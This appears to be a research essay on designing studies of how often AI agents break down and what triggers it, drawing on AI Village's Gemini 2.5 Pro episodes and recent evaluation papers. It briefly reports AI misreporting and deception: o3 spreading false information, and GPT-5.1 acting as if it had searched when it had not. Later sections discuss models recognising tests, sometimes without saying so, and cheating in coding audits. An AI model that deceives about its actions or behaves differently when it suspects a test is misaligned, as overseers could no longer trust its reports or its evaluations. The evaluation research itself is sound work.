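The longest published record for a single agent is that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, it had run for more than 1,427 hours, "generating unique mental health problems along the way". In 2025 it published a "Plea for Help from a Trapped AI". In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which claimed to have proof that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the computer system. It also built a simulation so that others could experience this.

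Whether these were breakdowns depends on the definition. Under the draft case definition, the plea would count as a distress spiral if the agent's logs from around that time show escalating despair, which the title alone can't establish. The agent called itself a trapped AI, but it is an AI, so that part of the description isn't an identity error. The manifesto is harder to classify as a breakdown because its central claim is a mistake about the world, which the definition excludes from identity crises, and its tone is suspicious rather than despairing or panicked. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of the agent, describes how it habitually blames hostile tools before checking and retracts only when shown logs. This sounds more like persistent bad judgement with occasional escalation than a series of separate collapses.

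If both episodes count and there were no others, the rate is 2 in 1,427 agent-hours, or 1.4 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 5. Leaving out the borderline episode and counting only the plea halves the rate to 0.7, with an interval from about 0.02 to 4.

Even so, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high for this agent, because the organisers mentioned the episodes that made good stories and may have left out milder ones. It is probably too high for agents in general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was chosen as the Village's best-known troubled agent, which biases the estimate upward just as choosing a viral transcript would. If ten other agents had each run as long without a breakdown, the combined rate for all eleven would be about 0.13 per 1,000 hours.

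The 1,427 hours are also less informative than 1,427 separate one-hour runs, because the agent keeps a written memory between sessions. A note about an adversary can influence its work for weeks. In that respect the record resembles one very long run with daily breaks. It can show how one agent's problems develop, but it gives little evidence of how a second copy of the same model would have done.

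The organisers also intervened in both episodes. In the earlier one, they fixed Gemini's computer and talked with the agent until it seemed better. In the later one, they asked the other agents to help over chat and let them take over its computer on request. The nine-minute recovery in the post's subtitle is counted from when help arrived, so it doesn't show how long the trouble would have lasted without help. The organisers also retire agents that derail the others, and they removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spread false information for months. Hours from later in the project may therefore come from agents less prone to breakdowns than the group the Village started with.

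A breakdown rate can also be wrong because the hours were miscounted. AI Digest's page of past goals appears to list 15 agent-hours for days 174 to 178, when several agents were taking personality tests. That is three hours a day, which looks like the length of the daily session rather than the agents' combined time. If seven agents took part in every session, the total would be 105 agent-hours, and a rate based on 15 would be seven times too high.

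After the personality tests that week, the agents began writing fiction together, with characters based on their results. A judge that didn't apply the rule excluding fiction could also have counted dozens of identity crises in a week that had none. AI Digest's summaries make such weeks easier to find, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies.

The organisers have done some counting. The posts listed by AI Village include one from September 2025 that compares models on politeness, cheerfulness and eloquence, and a guest post from February 2026 about the "drama and dysfunction" of two Gemini models. It is unclear whether anyone has counted breakdowns in the logs using a fixed definition and divided the total by the number of hours the logs cover.

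### Why the numbers are scarce

Privacy is a good reason for developers not to publish transcripts, since real logs contain customers' code, emails and business plans. But it is a weak reason to withhold totals, because a program can classify conversations and report only the count. Anthropic already publishes a share measured this way for other behaviour. Privacy also makes the count harder to check, because outsiders can't read the conversations behind it, and even the company's own staff may have permission to read only a few.

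Measuring rates in real use costs less than it seems, because customers have already paid for the runs and the developer only has to pay for a judge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading a 200,000-token transcript once costs $1.60, and reading 10,000 of them costs $16,000, plus a little for the judge's answers. Producing 3,000 new runs the size of those in the vending-machine simulation would take 75 billion tokens and cost about $600,000 at the same price, before any discount for reused text.

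People's time is the larger constraint. A transcript of 200,000 tokens has roughly 150,000 words, which takes about ten hours to read. Checking 500 unflagged transcripts of that length for missed breakdowns would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could manage that, but a university group or a volunteer reading the Village's logs probably couldn't.

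Companies may also withhold distress rates because they fear bad press. Some readers might mock the product and others might accuse the company of cruelty, and the first company to publish a rate would look worse than rivals that stay silent. This probably has some influence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the unflattering 39% rate for Mythos 5 is public. That figure appeared beside a much better one for a newer model, so a company that has reduced distress might be glad to publish the old rate for comparison.

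The lack of an agreed definition seems a more serious problem. When a model uses a file it was supposed to leave alone, software can record the event, and two laboratories will usually agree that it happened. They may not agree on when an apology becomes a spiral, so each company can choose its own measure, such as a looping bug or an average mood. A shared definition would also reduce the risk to companies' reputations, because a company could no longer look bad simply by counting more strictly than its rivals.

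Rates also go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and their successors came out 69 days later. From one release to the next, the rate of rule-breaking in the test environment fell from 21% to 3.1%, so the older figure was almost seven times too high for the new models. Safeguards change even faster than models. Anthropic revised its card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to explain that some of its welfare concerns applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

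A developer can easily measure a breakdown rate in ten weeks. Ruling out a rate above one breakdown per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a breakdown, which 3,000 agents running at once accumulate in an hour. But that count covers only the first hour of each run. If breakdowns tend to start after 200 hours, the developer has to wait at least that long to see them, however many agents are running. An outside project running one agent for four hours a day would need 750 days to reach 3,000 hours, and the model's developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

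Older models stay in use after new ones arrive, though. In November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still running in the AI Village, where its latest goal was to take a census of the world's AI agents.

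## How to design a study of incidence and triggers

A study can measure how often agents break down in ordinary work, or it can change their working conditions to find out what makes them break down. These aims need different runs, because ordinary work may contain too few breakdowns to compare causes, and a rate measured under provocation applies only to those conditions. A team that wants both should plan two studies that define a breakdown the same way.

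### Choosing the runs

The team first names the population that the rate should describe, such as every run a company's refund agents start in March. It then needs a sampling frame, the list from which it draws its sample. The list should include runs that crashed, timed out or did nothing interesting, because leaving any out changes the denominator.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. After the release, they counted the same misbehaviour in real traffic. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and all business, API and Codex traffic, and they say their rates best represent the remaining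 traffic. Most long agent runs are probably in the excluded traffic, so a breakdown rate measured on the rest would be of little use to someone running agents.

To estimate a rate per run, the team should sample whole runs rather than individual steps or messages. Williams and colleagues drew messages at random, which makes long conversations more likely to enter the sample. Suppose 99 runs have 10 steps each and one run has 1,000. About half of the steps in a random sample would then come from that one run.

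The sample should also cover the whole period. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from that model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A sample from a single week could therefore give a misleading rate even for an unchanged model.

Researchers outside the companies rarely have such a frame. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying chats from the public WildChat collection. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough rate, but they caution that nobody has checked whether public data works as well for agents.

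### Rules to fix before counting

The team should finalize the case definition and the judge's instructions before seeing any results. Williams and colleagues froze their graders and predictions before looking at the real rates for GPT-5.4. They also disclose that the predictions included a repair to their software made after the model's release, so readers can decide how much it matters. If a pilot shows that a definition needs changing, the team should exclude the pilot runs from the final rate.

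For each run, the log should record the model and scaffold versions, every message, and the start and end times. Khanal and colleagues logged each tool call with its arguments, result, time and token count, which is enough to calculate exposure in several units. An incidence study should also log why the run ended, when a person stepped in, and how long the agent spent waiting. If waiting time isn't logged, an agent that works for ten minutes a day and otherwise waits for email would add 24 agent-hours a day to the denominator.

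A run should end when the agent finishes its task or reaches a limit that is the same for every run. Cut-offs that respond to the agent's behaviour, such as loop detectors, save money but can hide breakdowns. As a compromise, the team could switch them off in a randomly chosen tenth of runs and see what happens after they would have ended the run. The team should also start runs in random order, so that a usage limit like the one in the pilot by Khanal and colleagues doesn't remove only the long tasks.

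Losing even a small share of runs can distort the count of a rare event. Khanal and colleagues planned 23,760 runs and had 23,392 in their final data, 1.5% fewer. If agents broke down in 0.5% of the completed runs, that would be about 117 breakdowns. If the other 368 runs were missing because the agents broke down, the true number would be about 485, roughly four times as high.

The study as a whole also needs a stopping rule. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and a team keeps adding runs until it sees one breakdown, then divides one by the number of runs. When the breakdown happens to come early, the estimate is far too high. Over many such studies, the average estimate would be 2.7%, more than five times the true rate. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias.

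### How many runs and how much money

The number of independent runs needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.25 percentage points, this gives about 3,060 runs, in which the team should expect 15 breakdowns. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 19,100 runs. At a rate of 0.05%, a margin of 0.025 points gives the same relative precision as the first case and takes about 30,700 runs.

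Comparing two agents takes more. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01²,

or about 2,300 runs of each agent. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200 of each, which is why provoked breakdowns are so much easier to study.

The cost depends almost entirely on the model and the length of the runs. Khanal and colleagues put their cost at $0.004 to $0.005 per run, using inexpensive open models. Jha and colleagues paid an average of $0.45 per run with GPT-5 and $2.38 with GPT-5.4. A vending-machine run of 25 million tokens costs $200 at the price used earlier of $8 per million input tokens.

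| Type of run | Cost per run | One rate (3,060 runs) | Comparison (4,600 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, open models | $0.005 | $15 | $23 |
| Short tasks with errors, GPT-5 | $0.45 | $1,380 | $2,070 |
| Short tasks with errors, GPT-5.4 | $2.38 | $7,280 | $10,950 |
| 25 million tokens at $8 per million | $200 | $612,000 | $920,000 |

Discounts for reused text would lower the cost in the last row, though an agent that drops the oldest part of its history at every step may not benefit much. A team with $20,000 could afford 100 such runs, and if none of them broke down, the true breakdown rate could still be as high as 3%. For long runs, most teams will have to use existing logs.

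These figures assume independent runs. Running each scenario three times, with the within-scenario correlation of 0.3 used earlier, would raise the 3,060 runs to about 4,900. Testing both agents on the same scenarios can reduce the number needed for a comparison. If their outcomes on a shared scenario also have a correlation of 0.3, about 1,660 scenarios would be enough, instead of 2,300.

### Screening in two stages

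The earlier example's method of using a judge as a filter also works with more than two groups of runs. A detector that takes little compute, such as a small language model, scores each run from 0 to 10 for signs of distress or confusion, and people read a different share of the runs at each score. Each run they read is weighted by the known number of runs it represents.

In an invented example, the team splits 20,000 runs into three bands:

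| Detector score | Runs | Runs read | Breakdowns found | Weight | Estimated breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 400 | 400 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 0 or 1 | 18,000 | 600 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,400 | 85 | | 100 |

The weight is the number of runs in the band divided by the number read, so each breakdown in the middle band counts as four. The estimated total is 100 breakdowns in 20,000 runs, or 0.5%. Dividing the 85 confirmed breakdowns by the 1,400 runs read would give 6%, which is 12 times too high, because the team chose most of those runs for their high scores.

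The lowest band causes most of the uncertainty. Finding no breakdowns in 600 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 0.5% in that band, or up to 90 missed breakdowns, which would almost double the total. The textbook formula for the standard error leaves out this uncertainty because it gives zero for any band with no observed breakdowns. Reading 3,000 of the band's 18,000 runs, and again finding nothing, would lower the limit to about 18. A single breakdown among the 600 would have added 30 to the estimate, so the readers need to be especially careful with transcripts that look clean.

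The team should hide the detector's scores, the model names and the conditions from the readers. It should also mix all three bands together, because readers who know that a pile contains only flagged runs will expect breakdowns and probably find more of them. At 15 minutes per transcript, one reading of all 1,400 takes 350 hours, and a second reader doubles that. Long transcripts take far more time, so readers may have to read only sampled sections, and the weights must then account for the sections they skipped.

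### Analysis and reporting

The main result should be a weighted count of breakdowns divided by exposure, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for the weights and the clustering. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends clustering standard errors by groups of related questions and comparing two models on the same questions. Its simplest formulas require large samples, so a study with only 15 breakdowns should use exact or simulated intervals.

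When a count is zero, Williams and colleagues add half an event to the count and one to the number of trials so that they can calculate the ratio between two rates. No breakdowns in 3,060 runs then becomes a rate of 0.016%. A study that does this should still report the original count of zero and the highest plausible rate, which here is 0.1%. Williams and colleagues also registered their main hypotheses in advance and reported the one that failed, which was that their simulated rates would, on average, predict better than assuming nothing would change.

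The following checklist has invented entries for the study of 20,000 runs:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model and scaffold versions, full prompt and list of tools |
| Population | All refund-desk runs started in March |
| Frame and exclusions | 41,000 runs, of which 1,000 had deleted logs |
| Sample | 20,000 runs drawn at random from the remaining 40,000 |
| Case definition | Full text, fixed on 25 February; no later changes |
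| Exposure | 20,000 runs, 31,000 agent-hours, 4.1 million steps |
| How runs ended | 18,900 finished, 700 reached the step limit, staff stopped 400 |
| Labelling | Detector version, runs read in each band, agreement between readers |
| Result | 85 breakdowns found, 100 estimated, 0.5% of runs (roughly 0.4% to 1%) |
| Signs of test recognition | Share of transcripts that mention a possible test |
| Data | Counts by band, and transcripts if customers allow it |

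### Experiments on triggers

The most reliable way to identify a trigger is to assign it at random. In a factorial trial, researchers vary several conditions at once, so every run helps to measure the effect of each one. Five suspected triggers could have these settings:

| Condition | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | All tools work | A tool that the agent needs fails five times |
| Rejection | The user accepts the work | The user rejects the first five answers |
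| Idle time | The next task arrives at once | The agent checks an empty inbox 50 times |
| Memory | The scaffold removes the agent's remarks about itself | The scaffold keeps them |
| Persona | Plain instructions | The agent has a human name and job title |

Five triggers, each either present or absent, make 32 combinations. If a trigger raises the breakdown rate from 10% to 20%, about 400 runs, with 12 or 13 in each combination, would usually be enough to detect the increase. Testing the five triggers in separate trials would take 2,000 runs. Detecting whether two triggers make each other worse takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single trigger's effect, if the interaction is as large as that effect.

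A trial of distress could use the same setup as Jha and colleagues, with a different case definition. Their software intercepts an agent's requests for files and web pages and returns an error with any chosen probability, while everything else works normally. For most types of error, they ran three wordings of each request six times, so that no single wording could decide the result.

A model that plays the user can spoil a comparison between conditions by changing more than the researchers intended. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios from four factors, including the purpose of the research and whether the agent worked alone. They told the model running the scenarios to look for bad behaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks alarming. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing pupils'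 homework for them, which some models refused to do. Researchers should therefore read some transcripts from every combination of factors to check that only the intended conditions changed.

#### Restarting from a saved point

When a breakdown has already happened, researchers can load the run as it stood earlier and let many copies continue. In an invented case, an agent despairs after a failed delivery, and the team starts 200 copies from each of four points:

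| Starting point | Copies that break down |
|---|---|
| 100 steps before onset | 4 (2%) |
| 30 steps before onset, just before the delivery fails | 6 (3%) |
| 25 steps before onset, just after it fails | 50 (25%) |
| 5 steps before onset | 120 (60%) |

The jump from 3% to 25% suggests that the failed delivery or the agent's immediate reaction to it was the trigger. To separate the two, the team can start another 200 copies after the failure but replace the agent's reaction with a calm one. The results apply only to this run, so the team should repeat the procedure with many runs, including some that never broke down.

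The copies also need the same files, emails and tool results as the original. Williams and colleagues tested how well a language model can imitate tool results, using about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent. Another model compared each imitation with the real continuation and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model gained access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Poor imitation can make an estimate badly wrong. In their ChatGPT study, one misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the replay differed from the real product.

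#### Control periods within a run

Researchers can also look for possible triggers in ordinary logs. For each breakdown, they compare the 20 steps before onset with 20 earlier steps in the same run. The model, task and persona are the same in both, so none of them can explain a difference. Epidemiologists call this a case-crossover design and use it to study questions such as whether exertion triggers heart attacks.

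Suppose that in 40 of 100 breakdowns a user rejected the agent's work only in the stretch just before onset, and in 10 only in the earlier stretch. The other 50 had rejections in both stretches or neither, and don't affect the comparison. The odds of a breakdown are then about four times as high after a rejection (40/10), with a 95% interval from 2 to 8. But if rejections become more frequent late in every run, they will misleadingly appear to cause breakdowns. Comparing the same step numbers in runs without a breakdown shows whether rejections increase there too. The method also can't test the effect of anything that stays the same throughout a run, such as a persona prompt.

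### Breakdowns too rare to count

Some breakdowns will be too rare for any affordable sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a failure with probability *p* per run is absent from *m* test runs but appears at least once in *N* runs after release:

(1 − *p*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ].

If a breakdown happens once in 100,000 runs on average, there is a 97% chance that it will not appear in a test of 3,060 runs but will occur at least once in the next million runs in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities as low as one in a billion, which are impractical to estimate by simple counting.

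An early study by Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated only the chance that a model would produce one particular token in response to artificial prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended the idea to broader behaviour, such as giving dangerous chemical instructions. They estimate a separate probability for each prompt, because a prompt that seems harmless in one attempt may still produce the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts. They then measure how this probability increases among the riskiest prompts and extrapolate the trend to a larger number of prompts.

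Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 0.1% chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least a 1% chance. If *p* is this minimum chance, the method assumes that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds, so the next values are 3.1 and 2.0. That gives a chance of at least 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. This example extrapolates from two points, while the actual method fits a line through the ten highest scores in the test set.

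When Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but a range from a tenth to ten times the estimate is too wide for an operator to plan staffing. The forecasts depend heavily on a few high scores, and Jones and colleagues assume that people will use the model as they did in the test. They tested for misaligned actions with multiple-choice questions rather than long runs.

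Applying the method to agents would also be expensive. Jones and colleagues could often get a probability directly from the model in one calculation, but a breakdown develops over many steps, so researchers would have to run the agent repeatedly and count the breakdowns. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost about $45,000 at $0.45 per run and $20 million at $200 per run.

Another approach reaches the rare event in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. Multiplying together the shares that pass each stage gives the probability of the most severe behaviour. They measured runaway length and repetition, which resemble Gemini's loops, and needed as few as 200 attempts. But their prompts are made by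 converting random numbers into tokens, so they are unlike anything a customer would type. They caution that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Studies of agents could restart runs from saved points instead of using the random prompts. In an invented case, 50 of 1,000 ordinary runs reach mild frustration (5%). The team restarts 20 copies from each of those 50 points, and 40 of the 1,000 copies reach clear despair (4%). It then restarts 25 copies from each of those 40 points, and 100 of the 1,000 copies meet the full case definition (10%). The estimated rate is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10, or 1 in 5,000. This takes 3,000 runs, and the same number of ordinary runs would contain less than one breakdown on average. The method suits spirals that build up gradually but helps little with an identity crisis that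 appears without warning. The estimate is also less certain than a reader might expect from 3,000 runs, because many of the copies share a few starting points.

All these methods are hard to check. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, checking one requires knowing the true rate, and finding that rate by counting takes the enormous number of runs the method was supposed to avoid. A team should at least test its method on milder breakdowns that are common enough to count.

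#### Automated auditors

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how likely rare events are and exploring what they look like. Anthropic's tool Petri is for exploration. A language model plays the user and the tools in a scenario with the model under test, and can go back and try again if the first attempt is unproductive. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) states that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". The scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

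Rewinding a conversation to try another branch also complicates the count. Suppose a scenario has four branches and the agent breaks down only in the second. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average across branches, which here would be 0%, 100% and 25%. None of these measures how often agents break down in ordinary use, where users don't rewind conversations to provoke a breakdown.

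Bloom, a companion tool, measures one behaviour at a time. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation rate as the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. One model writes every scenario to bring the behaviour out, and another, the auditor, keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns, so the rate doesn't show how often breakdowns happen in ordinary use. The choice of auditor can also change the result a great deal. In one test, the score of a model told to act increasingly peppy differed from the normal model's by about one point when GPT-5 was the auditor and by about six with the others. Bloom would be a quick way to find promising triggers for a randomised trial, but an operator shouldn't use its rate to plan staffing.

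### When agents recognise a test

If an agent recognises that it is being tested, the measured breakdown rate can be too high or too low, and traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether they came from tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The signs were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the task. In alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

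In one study, replaying real conversations brought all three measures of test recognition to within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Souly and colleagues had similar success with a simulated coding environment. On ordinary tasks, the best model could tell the simulated transcripts from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognised scenarios about sabotaging safety research as tests, because the subject was suspicious. Distress experiments may be easier to disguise because their scenarios, such as a failed delivery or a broken software test, are more mundane.

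Greater realism can also change the trigger. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models' mentions of testing fell by a median of 47%. Several models also took less unprompted initiative, probably because some no longer noticed the less obvious opportunities to misbehave. If a more realistic distress test produces fewer breakdowns, the researchers should check that the agent still encountered the failure meant to trigger them.

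*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing a model's awareness of a test made its behaviour better or worse, depending on the model. It also notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model was unaware. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), using real prompts, tools and code raised the realism score of simulated coding work from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often models cheated. This is mildly reassuring, but greater realism may affect cheating and despair differently.

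Long runs can also make an agent more suspicious. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), characters played by a language model grew more suspicious as they answered a series of test questions in one conversation, and one complained of being put through a "lightning round". If suspicion makes an agent calmer, the breakdown hazard will seem to fall during a test even if it rises in ordinary work. The most suspicious character had been told to be wary, so a persona prompt could affect both suspicion and distress.

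The best safeguard is to measure incidence from ordinary logs and use experiments only to study triggers. Researchers can also compare how often agents mention being tested in the experiment and in real use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for a new model. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the experiment. A stronger check is to add realism as a sixth factor in the trial. If rejection doubles the breakdown rate in both the plain and realistic versions, test recognition is unlikely to explain the effect.

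### When the model changes first

Breakdown rates go out of date quickly, but a small study needn't take long. If 300 agents work at once, 3,060 ten-hour runs take a little over four days. Five readers sharing the 350 hours of reading need about two weeks for one pass, or four weeks for two passes. The runs and the reading fit within the ten weeks between Anthropic's last two releases if the definition, detector and readers are ready when the model comes out.

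The rate measured on an old model can also be a useful first guess for a new one. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and nine of the rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. For eight of the 11 that changed more, replaying old conversations with the new model gave a better forecast than the old rate did. A developer could therefore replay recent agent runs with a new model before releasing it, then count breakdowns after the release to correct the forecast. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, which would miss a spiral that takes 40 steps to build. A study of agents would have to let the replayed runs continue past the first reply.

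Neither method can predict every breakdown. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, and no rate for an earlier model could have predicted that. Williams and colleagues say that replaying old conversations would have revealed this behavior before release because it was fairly common. A new kind of breakdown that occurs once in 100,000 runs would probably go unnoticed until customers encountered it.
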